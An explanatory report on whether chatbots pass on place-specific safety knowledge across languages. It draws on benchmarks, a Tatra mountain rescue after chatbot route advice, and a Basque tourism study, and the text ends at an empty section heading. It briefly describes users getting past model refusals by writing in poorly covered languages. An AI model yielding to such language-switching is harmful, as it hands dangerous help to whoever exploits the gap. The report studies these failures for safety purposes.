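# Does local safety knowledge reach people who ask in another language?

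## What has to happen for a local warning to reach someone who asks in another language?

Local hazard knowledge is information about a danger, or the right response to it, that applies to a particular place and exists mainly in that place's language. Examples include a closure notice for a mountain path and a regional health office's advice on a local tick-borne disease. People now ask AI chatbots about such hazards, and the chatbots answer in dozens of languages, whatever language the information comes from. Researchers call it cross-lingual transfer when a model answers correctly in one language using knowledge acquired in another. They have measured it mostly on general and exam-style facts, and seldom on warnings.

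Take an invented case. Rocks fall on a path in the Polish mountains, and the park authority closes the path and posts a notice on its website, in Polish only. Two days later a hiker who reads no Polish asks a chatbot, in Lithuanian or in English, whether the route is safe. For the warning to arrive, five things have to happen:

1. Somebody publishes the warning in a form that a computer can read.
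2. The model learns it in training, or software fetches it when the question comes in.
3. A question in Lithuanian or English leads to what the Polish text says.
4. The model matches the notice to this path and this date.
5. The answer states the closure clearly.

### Some terms

The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train the model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting billions of numbers inside the program until its predictions improve. Those numbers come to encode many facts. A model's parametric knowledge is the information it can produce from its training, without looking anything up.

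The language of a question affects which facts a model recalls. In the experiments of *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), models that explored a question through other languages recalled local facts that they had missed when they used only the language of the question. The models had no outside documents to draw on, and their parameters stayed the same.

The alternative is retrieval, in which software fetches documents, for example through a web search, and gives them to the model to base its answer on. Either way, the source language is the main language of the documents that record a fact, here Polish, and the query language is the one the user asks in, here Lithuanian or English.

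A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train on, however many people speak it. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a study of how researchers use the label, gives the example of Quechua, which has millions of speakers but lacks the resources for good language software. Polish has far more resources but is still a small part of the web. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026 and Polish at 1.8%. These figures are only a rough guide to the imbalance in training collections, which mix languages in different proportions.

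### Where the warning can get lost

The park authority may have good reason to write in Polish only. Emergency operators already work under time pressure, and *CrisiLangs* (2026) points out that issuing each alert in more than one language makes their job harder. The project behind the paper produced a set of 1,000 emergency events with matching messages to train models that draft such alerts. The messages are in English, Italian, Bulgarian, German and Greek, but not in Polish or Lithuanian.

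Some hazard knowledge never reaches a website. A ranger may post a warning only on a board at the trailhead. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* includes an observation by Feldman and Coto-Solano that in Indigenous communities, the most valuable language data often comes from elders and knowledge keepers, who may have the least access to technology. If only the older people in a valley know which slope gives way after rain, no later step, such as translation, can make up for that.

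A model's training ends on some date, usually well before its public release, so the model cannot have learned about a closure from two days ago. If the notice is online, a chatbot can find it only by running a search, and only if the search engine has already indexed the page. Training text may well mention longer-standing hazards, such as a gully that sheds rock every spring. Most research on cross-lingual transfer tests slow-changing facts like this, so its results apply better to standing hazards than to new notices.

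The question then has to lead to the Polish text. A Polish notice about a closed path would say "szlak zamknięty", while a Lithuanian would write "takas uždarytas", which has no words in common with it. A search engine that matches words will miss the notice unless the query is translated first. A model answering from its training can have a similar problem. According to the summary of earlier research in *Skill Issue* (2026), information acquired through one language "might be irretrievable in another". Even when a model gives the right answer in two languages, it has often stored the fact separately for each.

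*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an attempt to isolate this effect by controlling the text a model was trained on. The researchers took a model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text. They designed the experiment so that right answers in Persian would have to come from the English training, rather than from the Persian text or shallow cues in the question. Only a small fraction of the knowledge acquired in English transferred to Persian, and facts relating to Persian matters transferred at substantially lower rates than general ones. Facts needed strong coverage in the English text to transfer, but strong coverage did not guarantee that they would.

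The hiker's warning has to get from Polish into Lithuanian or English, and large commercial models train on far more text and languages, so we can infer little about them from the size of that loss. The pattern is still discouraging, because a path closure is a very local fact.

Even if the notice turns up, it may identify the path by a colour or number when the hiker has asked about a summit. A notice of last spring's closure can turn up after the path has reopened, and a dozen enthusiastic trip reports from earlier summers can outweigh one new notice. Mountain ranges also cross borders, and a rule on one side may not apply on the other. The language of the question doesn't help with any of these problems, since the Lithuanian question is about a path in Poland and a question in English could be about a path anywhere.

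Finally, the warning has to stay as strong when it is translated or summarized, since "closed" can become "may be difficult in places". Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, found that translations that look adequate can still distort how urgent a message is. They also had a small open model, Llama 3.2, rate the urgency of 100 disaster scenarios in 30 languages. It rated a message about a major gas leak in a residential area Critical in English, Low in Marathi and Not Urgent in Amharic. Human readers working in English and four other languages mostly agreed with one another about the scenarios. Llama 3.2 is a poor proxy for a current chatbot because it officially supports only eight languages, and some of the inconsistency came from the machine translations it read.

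The study also found a gap that may last longer. Its translation systems consistently did worse out of English than into it, so they were better at translating reports from people in danger than at translating instructions back to them. Even when the chatbot has found the Polish notice, a Lithuanian speaker may therefore get a worse translation of it than an English speaker.

### What the hiker sees

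Failures at all five steps look alike to the hiker. Perhaps nobody put the notice online, the search missed it, or the model wrongly treated it as outdated. In each case, the hiker could get the same pleasant, grammatical paragraph about a half-day route with fine views and a steep final section, with no sign that a notice is missing.

A confident tone is also a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions in five languages and add a phrase expressing a degree of certainty. When GPT-4o used a phrase of strong certainty, it was wrong about 15% of the time overall (11% in English and 18% in Mandarin). Models rarely use such phrases unprompted, and people tend to rely on plain, unhedged answers even more than on emphatic ones. The models tested date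 from 2024, and newer ones may express doubt better, but that would help the hiker only if the answer included the doubt in a form that a Lithuanian reader takes seriously.

Each step depends on the one before, so modest losses add up. If all five steps worked nine times in ten, independently of each other, the warning would get through about 59% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59). The nine-in-ten figure is made up, and real failures probably cluster, since a language with little text causes trouble at several steps. Anyone trying to fix the problem needs to know which step failed, because translating the notice into Lithuanian won't help if the chatbot never runs a search.

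### Four kinds of question

Some kinds of facts are harder than others to find and apply to the right place. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions by how their answers depend on place. Its benchmark is a standard test set of more than 220,000 multiple-choice exam questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. The hazard questions below are illustrations and do not come from the benchmark.

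| Kind of question | How the answer depends on place | A hazard question of this kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Region-agnostic | The answer is the same everywhere | Can a gas stove in a closed tent cause carbon monoxide poisoning? |
| Region-conditional | The right answer changes with the country or region | What number reaches mountain rescue? |
| Region-anchored | The question concerns one place, and widely available sources give the answer | Is Vesuvius an active volcano? |
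| Region-embedded | The question concerns one place, and mainly local-language or specialised regional sources give the answer | Which gully above a certain village do local guides avoid after rain? |

The first step in the sorting procedure is to check whether the right answer depends on whose laws or institutions apply. If it does, the question counts as region-conditional, even when it names a country. Checking this first suits hazards well because much of what looks like plain safety information depends on local rules, such as whether a drug needs a prescription or what the speed limit is on a mountain road. Romanou and colleagues also stress that a question's language does not determine its region, since their Spanish questions alone come from 20 countries and territories.

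The line between region-anchored and region-embedded questions is less clear, because it depends on a judgement about whether major English-language reference works reliably cover the fact. A language model, GPT-5.5, assigned the labels. Two human experts independently sorted a sample of 100 questions into the four categories and agreed on 76. The distinction is still useful, if only because the leading commercial models in the test scored lowest on region-embedded questions.

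The rockfall notice comes closest to region-embedded, since it concerns one place and exists in one language. But it is also temporary, and the four kinds don't distinguish temporary facts from lasting ones. The name of a traditional instrument will be the right answer to an exam question for decades, whereas the path may reopen on Friday. Exam results are evidence of whether a model has a local fact and can produce it in a given language, but hardly any evidence of whether it will detect that the fact has changed.

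### Two meanings of multilingual safety

Most research on multilingual safety asks whether a model refuses harmful requests in every language. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) review 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. They call a model safe if it avoids harmful, illegal, toxic, dangerous or biased content while remaining useful. Much of the work they cover concerns users who get around a model's refusals by writing in a language that its safety training barely covered. In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also treats a model's weaker languages as gaps that someone could exploit. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, object that existing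 multilingual benchmarks treat safety as "a binary refusal task".

The phrase can also mean that people get correct protective information in every language, which includes local hazard knowledge. The hiker has asked for nothing harmful, and a refusal would not help. An unusable answer can keep the count of harmful answers low and still fail someone asking about a closed path. Azime (2026), in *AfriGuard*, tested models on unsafe prompts in ten African languages and English. The models often gave no harmful help only because their command of the language was too poor to produce a usable answer. Azime does not accept this as a proper refusal.

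*All Languages Matter* (2023), an early multilingual safety benchmark, includes a category called commonsense safety, which covers texts that have no openly violent wording but lead to physical harm. Recognising the danger takes everyday knowledge. ChatGPT at the time did worse on this category than on any other, with a large gap between English and other languages. However, the category tested general rather than local knowledge.

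*OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (Inuwa-Dutse, 2025) describes an adversarial test of an open OpenAI model in Hausa, a major West African language. The model treated products that local people know to be rat poison and insecticide as safe to eat. Information about the chemicals' toxicity is not specific to the region, and the model may well have had it in English, but it seems to have lacked the link from the local names to the substances.

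## What do mountain rescues and travel tests show?

A case like the invented hiker's actually happened in the first week of July 2026, when two Lithuanian hikers followed a chatbot's suggestion, got stuck on steep ground in Poland's Tatra Mountains and needed a helicopter rescue.

### A shortcut across Świnica

The pair were heading for the Dolina Pięciu Stawów Polskich, a valley of mountain lakes, and wanted a quicker route. According to WP Tech's *Tatry* (2026), a Polish news report that draws on the rescuers' summary of their week, the AI pointed them to the Świnicka Ławka, a narrow ledge across the north face of a mountain called Świnica. The ledge runs roughly two-thirds of the way up the face, which is about 350 metres high. Experienced climbers with proper gear can cross the ledge in reasonable safety, but ordinary walkers take a serious risk. The two ended up in climbing terrain below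 a crag called Niebieska Turnia and could not get out by themselves.

Nearly everything known about the chatbot's role comes from one statement by the rescuers. Lrytas' *Lietuvių žygis kalnuose baigėsi gelbėjimo operacija* (2026), a Lithuanian news report, quotes the statement via the Polish site Onet. According to the statement, the hikers wanted to use AI advice to shorten their route, and the chatbot's advice was to cross by the ledge. Radio ZET's *Nietypowa interwencja TOPR. Turyści zabłądzili po wskazówkach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026) gives much the same account, but the two reports appear to share a source, so their agreement adds little evidence.

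Later and more distant versions are less reliable. Great Walks' *A.I leads Polish hikers astray* (2026), from an Australian hiking magazine, names the chatbot as ChatGPT, while WP Tech and Lrytas say only "AI". Its headline also wrongly calls the Lithuanians Polish. naTemat's *Zapytali AI o trasę w Tatrach. Skończyło się interwencją śmigłowca TOPR*, a Polish retelling from late November, says the pair asked for a full plan with times and mountain huts instead of a shortcut.

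The case cannot show a language failure. WP Tech, Lrytas and Great Walks do not mention which language the hikers asked in, or any Polish warning about the ledge that the chatbot failed to pass on. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists the case in its database of AI incidents as *AI Route Guidance Leads Tourists into Danger in Polish Tatra Mountains*. That entry records the industry, the type of harm and its severity, but neither of these details. The hikers may have asked in Lithuanian, English or another language, and a Pole asking in Polish might have been directed to the same ledge.

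If anything, the rescuers' account suggests that some local knowledge got through. The Świnicka Ławka is an obscure feature with a Polish name, and the chatbot apparently had information about it. But the hikers seem not to have known that the ledge is for climbers and dangerous for hikers. The chatbot may have lacked that information or left it out, or it may have given a warning that the hikers ignored. We can't tell which without the conversation, which nobody seems to have published.

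The Lithuanian report shows how such a fact can be lost in translation. Polish *ławka* means a bench or a ledge, but Lrytas translates Świnicka Ławka as "Svinicos perėja", which a Lithuanian reader would probably take for a mountain pass. Świnica has a pass, but it is a different place. The same article adapts the spelling of Świnica, translates the name of the valley, and leaves Niebieska Turnia in Polish. A hiker typing a question could do any of these, and each would give a search engine or model different text to match. However, nothing links this mistranslation to the hikers' own conversation.

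Visitors to the Tatras do find safety information split between English and Polish. TOPR (2026), the volunteer service that carried out the rescue, has an English page with general advice on planning, equipment and calling for help. For current trail conditions, it refers readers to a daily notice from the Tatra National Park. The avalanche bulletin and news items on the same page are in Polish. In October 2026, the news items included reports of two deaths on hard, icy snow and a complaint that many hikers had set out badly prepared despite repeated appeals.

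We can't tell from that autumn snapshot whether anyone issued a warning about the ledge in July. There may have been nothing new to warn about, because the ledge requires climbing skills every summer. A chatbot would have needed information about the terrain itself more than a recent notice.

The rescue is also a single case, which the rescuers themselves found unusual. TOPR counted 541 people rescued in the Polish Tatras over the summer holidays, 130 more than in summer 2025, but one incident is too little evidence to blame chatbots for the rise. naTemat mentions an earlier Tatra rescue that also began with a question to a chatbot. There could well be others, since rescuers usually learn that someone used a chatbot only if they are told.

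### Rescues where the local information was in English

Chatbot users have also needed rescue in places where the local information is in English, so a language barrier is unlikely to explain those cases. Great Walks describes a couple who followed an AI-generated route into backcountry terrain they were not equipped for and had to be rescued near Vancouver, Canada, in 2025. A similar rescue took place on Mount Shasta, California, in 2026.

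These cases show that a chatbot can miss a local hazard, or recommend a route that is too hard, even when everything it needs is in English, so language may not explain the Tatra rescue. To find out whether language makes such mistakes more likely, a researcher would need to know how often people ask for routes in each language and how often the advice is bad. News reports provide neither number. They also favor dramatic cases, so they are unlikely to include a hiker who asked in Lithuanian and got good advice.

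A small newspaper experiment separates two kinds of local information that the rescue cases combine. In November 2026 a reporter for WP Turystyka asked Google's Gemini to plan a one-day hike in the Slovak Tatras, an area she knew well (*Wklepali trasę w telefon i ruszyli w góry*, 2026). The plan covered 14 to 15 kilometres in five to six hours of walking, with stops at a lake and a mountain hut. It accounted for the seasonal closure of some trails and a maintenance break on the cable cars.

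The times, however, suited summer better than the snow and ice of November. Slovak rescuers were rating conditions in the High Tatras as bad and warning of very strong wind higher up. Gemini proposed starting at eight in the morning, and the sun was setting before four. The reporter thought the walking alone would take almost eight hours, so even without a break, the hiker would still be walking at sunset.

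The plan included the closures, but the conditions apparently did not affect its timing. This may be because a model can learn about yearly closures in training but not about the day's snow. That is only a guess, since Gemini may have looked both up. There was also only one query to one chatbot, with no second language for comparison.

In 2025 a chatbot presented the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" in Peru as a place to visit. According to Great Walks, the canyon doesn't exist, though Humantay is the name of a real mountain and lake near Cusco. This was a different sort of failure because park authorities don't post notices about places that don't exist, so there was no local warning to translate. A traveller who reads Spanish might find out sooner by searching local sites and finding nothing, but the chatbot would have had to treat the lack of evidence as a sign that the canyon might not exist.

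### ChatGPT on three Basque destinations

In a study published in 2025, tourism researchers in Spain asked ChatGPT the same questions in Spanish, Basque, English and Russian and compared the answers. Incidents cannot provide this kind of comparison, although the questions were about sightseeing rather than safety. They covered three seaside places in Gipuzkoa, a Basque province where Spanish and Basque are both official. Zumaia has about 10,000 inhabitants, Zarautz about 23,000 and Donostia / San Sebastián about 189,000.

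The researchers wrote six short prompts, such as "Places to see in N?", where N is the town's name. The prompts covered general sights, must-sees, less touristy places, local culture, activities with children, and wheelchair access. The researchers sent them all on one day, through OpenAI's programming interface, to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. They set the model's randomness to zero so that the same prompt should produce the same answer.

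The researchers also varied the names. Zumaia and Zarautz have the older Spanish spellings Zumaya and Zarauz, and San Sebastián can appear under its Spanish name, its Basque name or both. Using six prompts with each of these seven forms gave 42 answers in Spanish and 42 in English. In Basque, the researchers used only the three official names, which gave 18 answers. In Russian, they collected 108 because they tried the names in Latin letters and in several Cyrillic versions, with and without grammatical endings or the country's name.

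Two researchers coded all 210 answers by hand. They counted a town as recognised if the answer named at least one real, checkable place in the town. For the main comparison, they sorted each recommendation into one of four types: a specific place in the town, general advice such as "visit museums", a real place outside the town, or a place that doesn't exist. They also marked content errors, including wrong names, wrong categories, repetition and outdated information.

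Every answer in Spanish, Basque and English identified the town. In Russian, 17 of the 108 answers (16%) did not. All 17 were responses to the 66 prompts that gave the town's name in Cyrillic, a failure rate of about 26%, while the 42 Russian prompts that gave the name in Latin letters produced no failures.

Failures were also more common for smaller towns. The study reports failure rates of 72% for Zumaia and 22% for Zarautz, which fit 13 and 4 failures out of 18 Cyrillic prompts each. San Sebastián had none. Names with Russian case endings accounted for 9 of the 17 failures. Adding the country reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. For names in Latin letters, using the old or new spelling made no meaningful difference.

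A model that can't identify the village in a question can't warn about the gully above it, even if it has information about the gully. The result is less worrying for a Lithuanian asking about Poland, since Lithuanian and Polish both use Latin letters. The endings that Lithuanian adds to names may not be a problem either, because Basque also adds endings and the model recognised every town in the Basque prompts.

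Once the model had the right town, the differences were smaller. The Russian figures below come only from prompts with the name in Latin letters.

| Query language | Answers | Recommendations that named a specific place in the town | Share of all content errors | Errors per recommendation, with Spanish as 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 42 | 81.7% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Basque | 18 | 82.6% | 10% | 1.6 |
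| English | 42 | 76.5% | 31% | 1.7 |
| Russian | 42 | 76.3% | 43% | 2.9 |

The fourth column shows each language's share of all the errors in the sample, so a language with fewer answers looks better than it is. The last column corrects for this by dividing that share by the language's number of recommendations. Basque then loses most of its apparent advantage and is about level with English. Spanish still does best and Russian worst.

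The results partly support the researchers' view that the local languages give better answers. English answers were the longest, averaging 327 words against 302 in Spanish, 207 in Russian and 191 in Basque, but they were more generic than the Spanish and Basque ones. Basque answers had the highest share of invented places, at 3.4%, but that is only about five of roughly 150 recommendations, too few to support much. It is consistent with the idea that a model trained on little text in a language may invent details to fill gaps, even when that language is the local one.

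The kinds of error matter too. In Russian, 63% of errors were wrong names. Without those, Russian had about as many errors per recommendation as Spanish did with all its errors counted. In English, 57% of errors were wrong categories. The study's example is a palace described as a castle, which would do a traveller little harm, but calling a climbers' ledge a footpath is the same kind of mistake and could be dangerous.

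It is unclear how far these results apply to warnings. The test covered one small region and used one model, which is now well behind the best. The Basque sample was small, and the study collected only one answer per prompt, so it cannot show how much the answers would vary by chance. The programming interface doesn't search the web by default, so the test mainly measured what the model had learned in training, whereas chatbots today often search.

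The scoring is a bigger obstacle, because the researchers marked mistakes in what the answers included but had no list of what a good answer had to include. An answer about Zumaia could leave out the town's most important sight without counting as wrong, and a missing safety warning is the same kind of omission. The error type closest to a missed path closure was outdated information, such as recommending a site that has since closed, but it was not the main type of error in English or Russian. The study is decent evidence that the query language and the spelling of a place name affect answers about local places, but it provides very little evidence on whether those answers would mention a danger.

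### The missing tests of hazard advice

No published study seems to have asked chatbots the same question in several languages about avalanches, floods, wildfires, dangerous seas, wild mushrooms or emergency numbers, and then checked the answers against the local authority's information. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks. Llama 3.2 rated the urgency of disaster scenarios, which required no knowledge of a place, and the Hausa test on rat poison and insecticide did not compare answers across languages.

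This gap is surprising because some of the questions would be easy to score. TOPR gives 985 as the number for mountain rescue in the Polish Tatras, and 112 as the number to try if coverage is poor. Rescue is free on the Polish side, but many trails run along the border, and the Slovak service, which charges, is responsible for hikers who fall or stray into Slovakia. A researcher could ask about both sides of the ridge in Polish, Slovak, Lithuanian and English and mark the answers in an afternoon.

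Testing closures and avalanche bulletins would take more care. Testers would have to ask the questions in every language on the same day, with a copy of the notice then in force, and count a missing warning as a failure. The Basque results suggest trying several forms of each place name. Some of the hazards should also be well documented in English, to distinguish a model that cannot read Polish from one that gives poor mountain advice in any language.

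## How often does a fact recorded in one language come back in another?

Without a test of hazard advice, the nearest measurements come from quizzes about local trivia. The best known is ECLeKTic, released by Google researchers in 2025. A typical question would be who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The answer, Tobias Meister, is common on German websites and rare elsewhere, so a model that answers correctly in Korean probably learned it from German text.

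### How ECLeKTic works

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLEKTIC*, wanted facts that a model had met in only one language. They could not search the training text of commercial models, so they used Wikipedia as a stand-in. The test has five steps:

1. The researchers took the July 2023 Wikipedia in 12 languages and sampled 100 articles per language that had no counterpart in the other 11. Each article had at least 200 characters and at least 100 views that year.
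2. Google's Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Human annotators threw out general knowledge and added context for foreigners, so "Ambev" became "the Brazilian brewing company, Ambev".
3. Software translated the remaining questions into the other 11 languages, and a second group of people corrected the translations.
4. Each model received only the question, with no documents and no web access.
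5. Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the answers, using the relevant Wikipedia text as a guide.

This left 384 questions, each in 12 languages, for 4,608 versions in all. The languages are English, French, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish. Of the 384 questions, 64 came from Hindi and only 16 from German, so any result about German facts depends on very few questions.

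The test has two measures. Overall success is the share of all versions for which the model is right both in that version's language and in the source language. The transfer score is the same share among only the questions the model got right in the source language. Overall success is therefore the share of facts the model gets right in the source language multiplied by the transfer score.

The best model in the original test, Gemini 2.0 Pro, had an overall success of 41.6% and a transfer score of 65.0%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share of facts it answered correctly in their source language, about 64%, or roughly 246 of the 384.

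These figures are slightly too high because they seem to count the original question as one of its own 12 versions. The total of 4,608 is correct only if the originals are included, and a fact that a model knows in German always "transfers" to German. A transfer score of 65% means that models got each known fact right in 7.8 of 12 versions on average. Without the original, that becomes 6.8 of 11, or about 62%, and overall success drops to about 40%. The 64% stays the same, since the extra version raises both measures by the same factor. The correction matters more for weak models. A model that transferred nothing would still score 8.3%, and the weakest model in the test, Olmo 2 7B, scored 17.2%.

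### Alphabets, Hindi and model size

Transfer scores differed widely between pairs of languages. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score was 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese and 100% from German to Indonesian. Scores were highest between languages with the same writing system. Indonesian is unrelated to the European languages in the test, but it also uses the Latin alphabet and scored about as well as they did.

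Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, examined this more closely with five newer open models. After controlling for differences between the models, between the question sets, and in how well each model read the query language, they found that a shared script between the source and query languages raised the chance of a right answer by 12 to 13 percentage points. Neither a shared language family nor asking in the source language itself made a significant difference.

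The shared alphabet again favours a Lithuanian asking about Poland, but the model's reading ability also mattered. When a model scored ten points lower on a reading test in the query language, its accuracy on the local facts was nine or ten points lower. A model that reads Lithuanian poorly could therefore lose more accuracy than it gains from the shared alphabet.

The tests may cause part of the script gap, because an obscure name often has no standard spelling in another script. The model in the Basque study, for example, failed to recognise Zumaia in Cyrillic.

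Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred facts from Hindi into other languages much better than it transferred facts into Hindi, with average transfer scores of 78.6% and 59.6%. The lower score fits the results in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, where a model without any special help answered 47.4% of the ECLeKTic questions correctly in German and only 29.7% in Hindi.

The high score in the other direction is harder to explain. If models are weak in Hindi, the facts they get right in Hindi may be the better-known ones, which they would also get right in any other language. Some of the facts may also have been available in English, since much of the writing about India is in English. Either way, a good score from Polish into Lithuanian would not guarantee one from Lithuanian into Polish.

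Goldman and colleagues also compared seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to more than 70 billion. Transfer improved quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a fivefold increase in size beyond that added only about seven points. Overall success kept rising, mostly because the larger models got more facts right in the source language.

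### Scores for newer models

The Qwen 2.5 series and Gemini 2.0 Pro are now outdated, and scores began to rise soon after the paper came out. In April 2025, Goldman and Shaham (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.6% overall and 77.0% on transfer. By the same arithmetic, it correctly answered 68% of the questions in the source language, only slightly more than its predecessor, and about 75% of those in each other language.

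In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models on ECLeKTic and asked each question ten times. The table shows six of the models. The source-language column is the published target accuracy plus the published gap between source and target.

| Model | Right in the source language | Right in the other 11 languages | Transfer score | Hardness-adjusted score |
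| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5% | 60.5% | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5% | 45.2% | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8% | 44.1% | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9% | 44.5% | 66.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28.1% | 22.6% | 55.3 | 68.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8% | 25.4% | 61.0 | 82.2 |

These scores leave out the source language, so the comparable older figures are 62% and 75%, not 65% and 77%. Even that comparison is rough, because the prompts and the marking differed. The leading models have also advanced since June 2026, so the table may well understate what the best chatbots can now do. Settings also affect the scores. Gemini 3 Flash's transfer score fell from 78.0 to 68.0 when its reasoning was set to the minimum.

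In the first row, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell only eight points, from 68.5% in the source language to 60.5% in other languages, yet its transfer score suggests that it lost 22% of the facts it knew. The facts it kept account for about 53 of the 60.5 points (78% of 68.5). The remaining points, roughly seven, came from questions that it had got wrong in the source language.

Much of this is probably chance. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, especially on facts it has learned only weakly. Suppose a model gets a fact right half the time in Polish and half the time in Lithuanian. Its transfer score on that fact would be 50%, even though the language made no difference. The transfer score can therefore rise simply because a model recalls facts more reliably.

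Bajpai and colleagues tried to correct for this in the last column. They estimated how often a model is right in other languages about facts it gets right sometimes, usually or always in the source language, and gave each level of reliability equal weight. A score of 100 means that the language makes no difference on average. Gemini 3 Flash's transfer score was 12 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but on this measure it was barely ahead. The adjustment also weakens the Qwen result, since the levelling-off was in the unadjusted score.

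Bajpai and colleagues may be overstating the case when they describe progress on ECLeKTic as stalled. The median adjusted score was about 65 for models with training data from before January 2025 and 75 for later ones. But the earlier models were all open, while the later group included commercial models from Google and Anthropic, so the groups differ in more than age.

The column for the other 11 languages is the most useful one for the hiker. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the right answer in those languages almost twice as often as GPT-OSS-120B, which has a better adjusted score but gets far fewer of the facts right to begin with.

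### Asking in English instead

A traveller who doubts that a chatbot works well in Lithuanian might switch to English. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), a larger test from Meta, gives some idea of whether that helps. Native speakers of 31 languages wrote 500 questions per language about topics of local interest, based on popular Wikipedia pages. Professionals then translated the non-English questions into English.

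Most models did worse on these questions in English than in the local language, even though models are usually best in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about six points lower in English, and GPT-4o about three. Hindi was an exception. Models did better in English than in Hindi, which fits the idea that they are weak in Hindi.

The averages also hide differences between a model's answers in the two languages. Of the questions that a model answered correctly in either the local language or English, even the best models got fewer than half right in both. This is partly because the marking required answers to match the reference word for word. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so badly on the format in English that Hupkes and Bogoychev left it out of these comparisons. The models date from around 2024 and the best averaged only 34%, so the exact numbers matter less than the general finding that English is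 not a safe fallback for local facts.

MultiLoKo's most striking gap is that, for some languages, a model's score on local questions differed by more than 20 points from its score on questions translated from English. This gap needs careful interpretation because the questions are different and some sets may be harder. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) similarly criticizes MultiLoKo for describing such gaps without trying to separate their causes.

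### Does a missing article mean a missing fact?

ECLeKTic can measure transfer only if the facts were scarce in the other languages. The missing Wikipedia articles make that plausible but don't prove it. A fact can also appear on a fan site, in a newspaper or in an article on another subject. Goldman and Shaham checked only 12 editions of Wikipedia, and they accept that models may learn about the topics from other sources.

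In MultiLoKo, models averaged 24% on questions from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 21% on questions from less visited ones. Training collections tend to include all of Wikipedia, so the number of visitors should have made little difference if the models had learned the facts mainly from there. Hupkes and Bogoychev suggest that Wikipedia may not be the main source. However, the difference is small, and the less popular pages may just have produced harder questions.

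If a fact was available in English after all, a right answer in English doesn't show transfer, so this kind of error makes models look better than they are. Training on the test itself, which has been public in all 12 languages since 2025, would do the same. Goldman and colleagues also asked a second set of 964 questions from more popular pages, only in languages without an article on the topic. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was similar, at 67.8%. This weakens the objection that the original topics were too obscure to matter, but it relies on the same assumption about Wikipedia.

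A stricter check would look for the fact itself. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this by comparing linked articles in English and five other languages and keeping facts missing from the English article. It also dropped questions that a model could answer without the articles. But it gave the models both articles to read, so its results concern the use of documents rather than memory. The Persian experiment described earlier controlled the training text directly, and only a small fraction of the knowledge transferred. True transfer in large commercial models is probably lower than the ECLeKTic scores, but it is hard to say by how much.

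### Would a trail warning do better or worse?

A model would do worse on a new closure than on any ECLeKTic question, because the closure comes after its training. For long-standing hazards, its performance depends on who has written about them. Climbers from many countries may have described a well-known ledge in English, in which case the model hardly needs to transfer anything from the local language. A gully mentioned only on a village website is a harder case than the ECLeKTic facts, which all come from Wikipedia articles that people read.

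The type of fact can make a large difference. Qwen 2.5 7B had a transfer score of 23.5% on ECLeKTic, but *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) reports 74.7% for the same model on questions about music, films and sport. The two tests may calculate the score slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain a 51-point gap. None of these percentages is a reliable estimate of the chance that a rockfall warning reaches someone who asks in another language.

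Bajpai and colleagues consider tests of unaided recall less important in practice because chatbots can often search the web. Goldman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash got nearly everything right when they gave it the correct article in the source language. A chatbot would still have to find that article, and a hiker may make this harder by typing a mistranslated name. ECLeKTic's annotators made sure that each test question identified its subject clearly to a foreigner.

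The test questions in ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo also ask for the missing fact directly. A fair equivalent would be "Is the Świnicka Ławka suitable for ordinary walkers?" The two Lithuanians wanted a shortcut, so the chatbot would have had to mention the danger without being asked, which neither benchmark measures.

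## Why can a model know a fact in one language and miss it in another?

If a model gives a fact correctly in Polish but wrongly in Lithuanian, the fact must be in its parameters. A rough account of how the model produces an answer helps explain why it fails to retrieve the fact when asked in Lithuanian.

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, then changes those numbers in a series of steps called layers. Researchers call the numbers at a given layer a representation. Two sentences can have similar representations even if they have no words in common.

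A model could share a fact between languages in two ways. It could give "the path is closed" nearly the same representation in Polish, Lithuanian and English, so that anything it learns from Polish text is also available for a Lithuanian question. Or it could translate internally, holding the fact in one main language, usually English, finding the answer there, and converting it into the language of the question.

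### The English answer in the middle layers

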